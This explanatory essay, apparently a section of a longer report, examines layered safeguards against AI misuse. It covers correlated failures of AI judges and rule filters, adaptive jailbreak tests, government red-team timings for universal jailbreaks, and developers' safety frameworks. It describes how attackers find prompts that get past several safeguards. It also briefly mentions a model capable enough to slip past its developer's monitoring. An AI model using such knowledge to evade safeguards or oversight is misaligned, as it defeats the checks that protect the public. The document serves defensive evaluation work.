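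Both editions describe the layers as independent. In nuclear power, where Wreathall learned about defence in depth, engineers have to design for independence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that operators can use equipment from different manufacturers in case one type has an unknown fault. It also cites Leveson's observation that the approach suits nuclear plants partly because operators can shut them down to a safe state. An AI company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot take back an answer someone has already read.

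### When an extra layer does harm

Correlated failure can make a second layer useless. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that an extra layer can even make a system less safe. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites, and he gave three ways this could backfire.

The first is a shared failure that the new layer causes. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others, which he assumes happens in 40% of engine failures. If each engine had a 1% chance of failing during a flight (an invented figure), the chance of losing all power would be 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two and about 1.2% with three. A second engine would make the aircraft safer, but adding a third would make it less safe than it was with one.

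For guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This shows that guards can be a threat, but not that hiring more of them increases theft. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that a larger force can also help. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 should make little difference, and a larger force can more easily require two people to be present for critical tasks.

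Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. As the simulated managers hired guards, security rose at first, then fell before reaching the target. It fell because the managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while the force grew, which made infiltration easier. The result follows from that assumption and isn't evidence about real sites, but it suggests that supervision should increase along with the number of guards.

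An AI filter that misses a request does not normally disable other filters, so this danger is smaller for software than for engines. It is more realistic with the people who manage the filters. If a company's reviewers can exempt a customer from several filters at once, one corrupt or careless reviewer can defeat all of those filters, and each new reviewer with that power adds to the risk.

Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. Unlike an engine, a guard can know about a backup and may take less care because of it. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and falls to 0% with six.

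Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to nearly 100%. No public data show which curve is right. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so a bigger force might make each of them more willing to fight.

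The evidence is better for a related problem, adding people too quickly. Bunn cites interviews and other information suggesting that some US nuclear plants responded to tougher security rules after 2001 with longer shifts, hurried hiring and low pay. Tired or poorly vetted guards provide worse security even if nobody is shirking.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, yet its switches were apparently upside down. But we can't tell from this case whether fewer reviewers would have found the fault. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking wasted effort and made shared failures worse. The staff who maintain software filters might shirk, even though the filters themselves do not. Staff on two specialist teams may also each assume that a harm on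 the boundary between their areas is the other team's responsibility.

The third mechanism is overconfidence, where people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan cites research showing that child poisonings rose after laws required safety caps on aspirin bottles, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. His main case is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had two rubber seals in each joint. The night before the 1986 launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had made both seals less flexible, and both failed.

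Others explain the decision by pressure to launch on time, or by NASA's gradual acceptance of risks that had not yet caused an accident. Sagan's reading is compatible with both, and it explains why the managers found the second seal reassuring. The seals also shared a cause of failure, because the same cold affected both. This fits the simulation, in which overconfidence left the system more exposed to shared failures but did not reduce security by itself.

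Overconfidence probably applies to AI more directly than Sagan's other mechanisms, because developers often add safeguards so they can release a more capable model. This is reasonable if they know how good the safeguards are. A developer who wrongly assumes its safeguards fail independently may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Some specialists thought Sagan too pessimistic. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman accused Sagan of overemphasising the pitfalls of redundancy, and that Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard might not be able to do the whole job. The same doubt applies to some layers of defence against AI misuse. An identity check can't be used to assess a scientific question, and a classifier can't be used to confirm that a customer's laboratory exists, so neither can replace the other if it fails, though both may be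 worth having. Sagan's argument is best read as a reason to check how a new layer affects the existing ones, and Bunn reads it in much the same way.

### An opponent who looks for the holes

The Swiss cheese model doesn't include an attacker, although Reason's list of unsafe acts did include sabotage. Perneger notes that the model draws attention "to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Its holes line up by chance, as they might when a tired nurse works on a day when the pharmacist is away. Someone trying to misuse an AI system can instead search for an attempt that every layer misses, and use it again if it works.

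An attacker can also respond to a repaired hole by looking for another one. When a hospital stores two similar drugs on different shelves after a mix-up, it makes that mistake less likely, and nobody is trying to find another way to mix them up. Bengio and colleagues describe AI security as a game of "cat and mouse", in which developers fix the weaknesses they discover and attackers look for new ones. The average miss rate from last month's tests may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do this month.

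Bunn argues that a nuclear site's guard force has no single percentage of effectiveness, because one that easily defeats three attackers may lose to ten. US regulators deal with this by specifying a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Mock attackers then try to break in, with both sides carrying equipment like that used in laser tag. The guards know when they are being tested, so shirking at other times may go unnoticed, but the tests have exposed real weaknesses.

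AI developers also use red teams, groups who act as attackers. Bengio and colleagues caution that the results depend on who is in the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use, and that failing to find a weakness does not mean the risk is low. In Swiss cheese terms, the size of a hole depends on who is looking for it. A layer that stops nearly all novices may stop few experts, so anyone reporting a miss rate should also describe the attacker.

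### The space between two stacks

The drawing also has only one stack and one arrow. A company with separate defences against biological misuse, cyberattacks and influence operations needs at least three stacks, each facing its own hazard. The model doesn't show the space between those stacks. A harm that falls into this coverage gap meets no slice at all, which is a different failure from slipping through a hole in one.

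Connection gaps are just as hard to show in the model. A team that adds slices to its own stack still doesn't learn what another team has seen of a compound operation.

Reason's 1990 model accounts for gaps between the three stacks of defences better than the Swiss cheese model that replaced it, because its first planes, senior decisions and line management, can apply to all three. There is a latent condition if managers have never decided who handles a harm on the boundary between two teams, or when one team should pass a weak suspicion to another. Nothing goes wrong until someone exploits it, and even then there may be no active failure, because each team has done its own job correctly. Managers can find such gaps before an incident by comparing the teams' responsibilities and looking for harms that no team is assigned to handle.

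## Experiments on whether AI safeguards fail together

Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that separately written programs would tend to fail together, but they had no measurements to check the idea against. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, described the first experiment designed to test it. They compared 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification. Leveson is the safety engineer who criticised the Swiss cheese model for treating barriers as independent.

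Each program had to read radar data for a simplified anti-missile system and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Before accepting a program, they ran it on 200 random inputs, using different inputs for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

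Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from bad habits students picked up from the same teachers.

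Often, people working alone had made the same mistake. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student overlooked one of the ways this can happen. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail. But shared mistakes did not always produce shared failures. Four programs contained the same error in comparing angles, yet it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

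Knight and Leveson tested small programs for a single problem. They concluded that a system built from several versions of a program might be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that writing several versions was useless. The experiment was controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some of the method's supporters of describing their work inaccurately.

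Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity played no part in the shared failures in their experiment.

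Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, about a third as often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, so the benefit depended heavily on which programs were in the group.

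### Rules and AI judges

Similar experiments on AI safeguards are very recent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on AI agents, models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer. One wrong action can delete a company's database, so developers often have one or more safeguards check each action before it runs.

Yang tested five such safeguards on 1,119 actions from prepared collections. The correct response was to block 560 of them, allow 379, and only give a warning for the other 180. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that each search an action's text for a particular pattern. The other four were AI judges, ordinary chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Three were Anthropic models and one was recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

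Misses by two of the judges overlapped heavily, while misses by the rules and a judge did not:

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a φ of about 0.43 in the joint-miss formula. One judge missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judge caught 30 of those 59, while the rules caught 52, even though the rules were slightly less accurate overall than the second judge.

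Using judges from different suppliers did not solve the problem. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the other judges' misses overlapped with one another. A company that buys a second judge from a competitor may therefore gain less than it expects. A different method of checking did seem to help. The rules match text, whereas all the judges interpret what an action means, so an action that misleads one judge about its purpose may well mislead another.

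To compare pairs, Yang calculates an equivalent number of layers. This is the number of independent, equally good layers that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges in the table, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to just over 2.

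Two layers that fail independently always score 2, while two equally good layers that miss exactly the same actions score 1. The lowest possible score is higher when one layer is much worse than the other. For example, if one layer misses 10% of actions and the other misses 50%, including all of that 10%, they still score about 1.5. A score of 1.5 could therefore mean that a second layer is fairly useful or that it is worthless, depending on the miss rates.

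Each pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, while the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers, less than two independent judges would have been.

These ranges count an action as missed if a judge referred it to a human instead of blocking it, whereas the miss rates in the table count a referral as a success. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as successes and 9.8% if they do not. Yang found that counting referrals as successes reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that made the most referrals. A referral protects a company only if someone reads it in time and makes the right decision, and Yang had no data on human reviewers.

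### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Companies usually test a safeguard by itself and report how much it catches. Yang examined whether such results predict how much the safeguard adds when combined with others. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a further layer caught, then added up the four counts.

A fourth judge caught 22 and the rules caught 86, although the two missed dangerous actions at almost the same rate when used alone (13.3% on average for the judges and 13.9% for the rules). Adding a different kind of check therefore helped more than adding another judge of similar accuracy.

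The rules' advantage was smaller when referrals counted as successes, at 31 actions to 21. Most of the 31 came from the one set of judges without the judge that often made referrals. The other three sets left few misses for any new layer to catch.

Making one layer more accurate can also add nothing to the combined defence. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no action that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, caught nine that the judges had missed. The full set of rules contributed far more than this list, so the result does not favour weak safeguards. But a developer choosing between two layers does have to test each one together with the layers already in place.

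Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that they were independent. A test planned for that purpose was inconclusive because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation. The rules' success also depended on the actions tested. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, a field they weren't written for. When Yang tried a collection of risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most of them, and pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

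The miss rates also changed with the model version. One version of a judge missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. An older version missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms, though differences in how Yang ran the tests may explain part of this. Despite these changes, the judges still missed many of the same actions as one another, and the rules missed different ones. The finding about which layers overlap is therefore likely to hold longer than any particular miss rate.

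It is unclear why the judges' misses overlap. The judges may share blind spots, or some actions may be difficult for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's argument. Yang's estimates of the share of excess joint misses due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method of calculation. The cause matters for what a company with two judges does next, though not for how much gets through today. Retraining one judge could remove a blind spot but might do little about actions that every judge finds difficult.

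The experiment's largest limitation is that the actions were fixed in advance and nobody was trying to beat the safeguards. Yang warns that a score near 2 does not mean the safeguards will stop someone who deliberately chooses actions that both layers miss.

### Seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an open model, against simulated attackers that adapt. They used 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. Two safeguards were filters that look for unusual text, and two were detectors that read the model's internal activity. The others were a separate AI classifier, an instruction reminding the model to refuse, and a method that tries several altered copies of a request and uses the majority result.

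Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who discuss layered safeguards often confuse three questions. The first is whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard when the attacker tailors the wording to that safeguard. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same message, which the joint-miss formula describes. The third is how much gets past the complete set when an attacker must beat all of it at once. Answering one question does not settle the others, just as a burglar who can open each of two locks with a different tool may have no tool that opens both.

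The first attacks were tailored to each safeguard. The classifier stopped nearly all of them, so it had few failures to correlate with those of the other safeguards. Across the 15 pairs of other safeguards, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times on the model with no safeguards and compared the runs. The correlations between these runs averaged 0.62, which serves as a baseline. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded it, by at most 0.026, while the three correlations used to calculate it differed by as much as 0.094. The experiment therefore could not distinguish any pair's correlation from the baseline.

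The most likely explanation for the correlation is that the model complies more readily with some harmful requests than with others, whichever safeguard is present. Adjusting for this difference removed 71% of the average correlation. This does not make the safeguards independent, but it means a developer could not have used these correlations to choose which ones to combine.

An AI system graded whether each answer was harmful, and its verdicts differed in 4.7% of the pairs of repeated checks. To see whether this affected the result, one researcher judged hundreds of answers by hand, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader. When these judgements replaced the grader's, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline, so the conclusion did not change.

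When all the safeguards received the same 800 messages, one of the text filters and one of the detectors blocked none of them. Both passed on the unprotected model's answers, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1. A correlation that high would normally mean that the two safeguards shared every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the unprotected model on the same messages to distinguish safeguards that share weaknesses from safeguards that block nothing.

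This result also weakens the case for relying on simple rules. In Yang's experiment, rules that matched text were the best complement to an AI judge, but the two text filters here stopped almost none of the messages from an attacker that had adapted. The filters and tasks differed, so the experiments don't contradict each other, but Yang's rules might well perform worse against someone trying to avoid them.

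### What happened when the layers were combined

The classifier was so much stronger than the other six safeguards that it hid their effect. Attackers succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model, 3% with the classifier alone and 2% with all seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six without the classifier.

They calculated from the separate tests that 47% of attacks would get past all six safeguards. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so the other five reduced successful attacks by much less than they had calculated. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair alone.

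The classifier's result depended on the attacker. The first kind of attacker got past it 3% of the time, while a second kind, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, got past it 19% of the time. The other six safeguards all did better against the second attacker, as expected given its fewer attempts. A company that had tested only the first kind of attack would have had no warning of the classifier's weakness.

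Combining the safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless requests with each safeguard separately, and 60 were refused with at least one of them. With all seven safeguards together, 83 were refused. The additional 23 had not been refused with any single safeguard, probably because some safeguards rewrite what the others receive. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the seven safeguards together refused all but two.

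Few companies would sell a product that refuses 83% of harmless requests. A developer would have to loosen some of the safeguards and then measure again how much misuse gets through. Separate tests underestimated both misuse and false refusals.

The exact figures probably do not apply to current products. Vicuna and Llama 2 (used in a second round of tests) date from 2023 and are small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The best current models are far more capable, and their developers have put much more work into safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested only single-message attacks, and they do not extend their findings to the largest models.

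Newer models won't necessarily make these experiments easier. A correlation between failures is hard to measure when there are few failures and impossible to measure when there are none, so the better a company's safeguards are, the more attempts its testers need to find out whether the layers fail together. Llama 2 resisted attacks better than Vicuna, and the three estimates of its baseline ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. It also refused half of the harmless requests with no added safeguards, and all of them with the seven in place.

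### How strength differs between harm areas

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of safeguards by how long experts take to break them. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested.

AISI compared how long it took to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The newer model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It links such improvements to additional layers, including better refusal training and monitoring, and to faster repair of known weaknesses.

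Safeguards against other harms had not improved as much. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported that getting past one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories (Davies, 2025). An average for the whole model would hide this roughly 30-fold difference.

AISI suggests several reasons for such gaps. Some safeguards, such as an additional monitoring model, work only on the category they were built for. Areas with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without annoying customers. How much effort companies put in matters more than how capable the model is. In a separate competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI also found gaps within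 individual harm areas, where some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

The number of hours an expert needs to beat a safeguard is easy to understand but hard to convert into an estimate of risk. A safeguard that takes 40 times as long to beat does not necessarily prevent 40 times as much misuse. Seven hours may discourage a curious person but not a well-funded group, and once a technique has leaked, the next person can use it in minutes. AISI also notes that an answer that breaks a company's rules may be wrong or useless to a novice. The 10-minute figure combines several kinds of harm, so it does not show how cyber misuse compares with influence operations.

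Newer results suggest that cyber safeguards have improved. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The better biological safeguards had taken about as long to jailbreak the year before. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap has closed.

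AISI shares its findings with the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the GPT-5.5 test, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Published times of this kind therefore often apply to safeguards that have since changed.

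OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the company's own measurements of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods. These percentages can't be compared with AISI's figures in hours, because a model that refuses nine attempts in ten may still comply when an expert keeps trying.

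### Testing one model in several harm areas

FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, has come closest to testing whether protection in one harm area extends to others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

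They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for xAI's Grok 4.5 and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, estimates that finding one costs $58 for the weakest model and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. For the weakest model, cyber misuse was the cheapest area, at $24. FAR.AI expects attackers who fail with one model to try another, but it did not study real attackers.

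The good results for the two strongest models cover only a fixed set of widely available techniques. Timm and colleagues did not test techniques that adapt to the model under attack. They found nothing that worked reliably against GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, but OpenAI reports that the model refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber tests. OpenAI may have used stronger attacks, or tested the model without its usual classifiers.

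The most direct evidence on whether threat-specific defences add up comes from a comparison of two versions of Grok. When experts guided the choice of attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more, so whatever xAI did to protect against biological misuse did not carry over. The comparison covers only one developer, and Timm and colleagues don't explain what xAI changed, but AISI's results for a single model show the same kind of imbalance.

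Weaknesses, however, did spread across areas. Many of the expert-guided jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in three or more of the five areas. One technique can defeat a company's chemical, explosive and cyber safeguards if they all depend on the same underlying training, even if the company thinks of them as separate. Jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found by random search more often worked in a single area, so less skilled testers might underestimate the overlap.

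These two results are a reason to develop some defences jointly across harm areas. Fixing a shared weakness could help in several areas, whereas a filter for one area doesn't protect the others. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning and its answer, but they did not test whether adding these checks to the weaker models would close the gaps between areas.

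Testing each model by itself also does not cover every kind of misuse. Researchers have found that people can misuse several models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Monitoring across accounts can catch misuse that checks on single requests miss. OpenAI reports that it improved Astra's safeguards partly by making them better at using context from several conversations, but it has given no separate figure for how much this helped.

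Almost all these experiments test layers against one threat at a time. The dangerous actions in Yang's study were all things an agent might do to computer systems or data. AISI timed attacks on biological safeguards separately from attacks on other safeguards. Even Timm and colleagues, who covered five areas, scored each request within its own area. Such experiments can reveal strength gaps and shared weaknesses, but not connection gaps.

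None of these experiments splits the parts of a compound operation among separate defences to test whether anyone recognises the whole. A realistic test would also have to include the false alarms from many legitimate customers. FAR.AI's five areas leave out influence operations, and refusal rates would be a poor measure of protection against those anyway.

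## What safety frameworks and laws cover, threat by threat

Experiments can show how strong a safeguard is, but the main evidence of whether its developer has promised to keep it is the developer's safety framework. In a framework, a developer names the severe harms it watches for, sets capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection), and describes the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches one. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks, and legislators in Europe and the United States have since built on them.

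The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Two thresholds; classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users | Two thresholds; safeguards required before release, and at the higher level during development | One critical threshold and one lower; review of safeguards before release |
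| Chemical | Same thresholds as biological | Same thresholds, judged mainly by biological tests | Same thresholds as biological |
| Cyber | No threshold | Two thresholds, with safeguards required as for biological | One critical threshold; review of safeguards before release |
| Influence or manipulation | No threshold; usage policy | No threshold; usage policy and monitoring | One exploratory critical threshold; review of safeguards before release |

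A company may have safeguards against a threat even if its policy sets no threshold for it. Anthropic runs classifiers against cyber misuse, though its policy has no cyber threshold. In December 2025 it also published a separate compliance framework with capability tiers for cyber offence, so someone who read only the better-known policy would underestimate the company's commitments.

The companies agree most closely on biology. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for models that help people who have basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and a higher one for models that help create new kinds. All three companies group chemical weapons with biological ones. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests, because biological attacks could be worse, and uses the results as indicators of both biological and chemical risk. This saves effort, but it could underestimate the danger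 of a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

The companies commit to different things when a model reaches a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for its "Critical" level, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had. The promise became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's staff design and test safeguards for the capability in question rather than fixing them in advance, and for critical thresholds they must also write a safety case.

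Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same problem arises in Hirshleifer's dike example, where the islander who builds the lowest section determines how well the whole island is protected.

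None of the three frameworks has a threshold for compound operations, though each connects threats in some way. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken its control of every other risk. Anthropic promises to assess each threat and then the overall risk, but doesn't explain how it will get from the individual assessments to the overall one. Google DeepMind tests general abilities such as reasoning and tool use, but its framework covers only the safeguards for each specific threshold. A model slightly below both a biological and a cyber threshold would trigger neither, even if someone could combine the two abilities.

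Companies also divide vetted access by field. Anthropic runs separate vetting programmes for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic made Fable generally available in November 2026 with strong safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI instead offers specialised models. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for security researchers, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards on a model for life scientists.

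This means a security firm does not have to prove that it runs a safe laboratory. But a check on a customer's security work is little evidence of what they might do with biology, so approval in one field is a poor reason to relax safeguards in the other.

### How influence operations left one list and joined another

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks. The company removed it in April 2025 and moved the work to its usage rules and misuse investigations. It said it did so because many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as provenance labels, and because persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider update split safety experts, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

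The first reason is a good one, because tests before release can measure how persuasive a model is but not whether someone will post its output under invented names. The second depends on how a company measures harm. A covert campaign could change the result of an election without killing anyone or damaging property, so a threshold set in deaths and dollars of damage would miss it.

Legal requirements brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets those requirements, names harmful manipulation as a risk, including influence operations and election interference. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI addresses mainly through monitoring after release. The contents of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), from November,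 still list only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical threshold for harmful manipulation, which it still describes as exploratory. To study the problem, Google DeepMind (2026) ran experiments that randomly assigned people to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after, and also observed their behaviour afterwards.

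This is more than the other two companies offer, but it addresses only part of the problem. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". In many influence operations, the audience reads comments or articles that someone used a model to write, and never interacts with the model itself. A model far below the threshold could still produce ten thousand such comments cheaply, so monitoring accounts would still be necessary even if the threshold worked perfectly.

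### What outside audits found

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Each of these four areas has equal weight. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

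Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last at 8%. The low scores partly reflect a standard taken from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is a better guide to what is feasible now.

Most companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining why they had left others out. OpenAI listed five conditions that a risk must meet, but Stelling and colleagues found that it did not explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them. This criticism seems slightly harsh for persuasion, since OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm, though it did not show how it had applied that definition.

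No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. A few mentioned that red teams might come across new risks, but none committed to a process for finding them. A company that tests thoroughly for biological and cyber misuse can therefore miss a harm outside those two categories.

The ranking depends on what the auditors counted. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks and placed Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch also considered evidence such as published research, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, and they disclosed this connection. Their score for Anthropic applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

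Auditing documents also can't show what companies do, so a company may score well while breaking its promises, or badly despite strong private practices. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite committing to share evaluation results. Even a company that keeps its promises may score well with a threshold too high to be useful, because the audit checks only whether a threshold exists. The experiments on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found many working jailbreaks, although both models' developers had published frameworks.

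In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to make the thresholds comparable. On cyber misuse, they found that OpenAI's lower threshold and Google DeepMind's only one describe roughly the same danger. But OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm is likely, so a model could reach OpenAI's without reaching Google DeepMind's. They found no equivalent elsewhere to OpenAI's higher threshold. They counted Anthropic as having no cyber threshold, which is true of its main policy but ignores the tiers in its compliance framework.

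They propose to convert all such thresholds into expected harm. For each route an attacker might take,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all routes. In an invented example, attackers without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, of which $200 million is due to AI.

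Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. Ordinary public access through the company's servers counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less than 1. If vetted access counted as 0.2, the added harm in the example would fall to $40 million. This would let a regulator treat a dangerous model with a few vetted users like a weaker model with millions of users.

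Anterola and colleagues' method is more developed than the numbers they put into it. They chose many of the cyber values themselves, as illustrations. They concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any numerical minimum, and they don't cover manipulation. Their cyber model also uses the same success rates for attackers of different skill and ignores correlation between the stages of an attack. Both simplifications could understate the danger, for the same reason that varying skill made the invented biological and cyber operation more likely to succeed.

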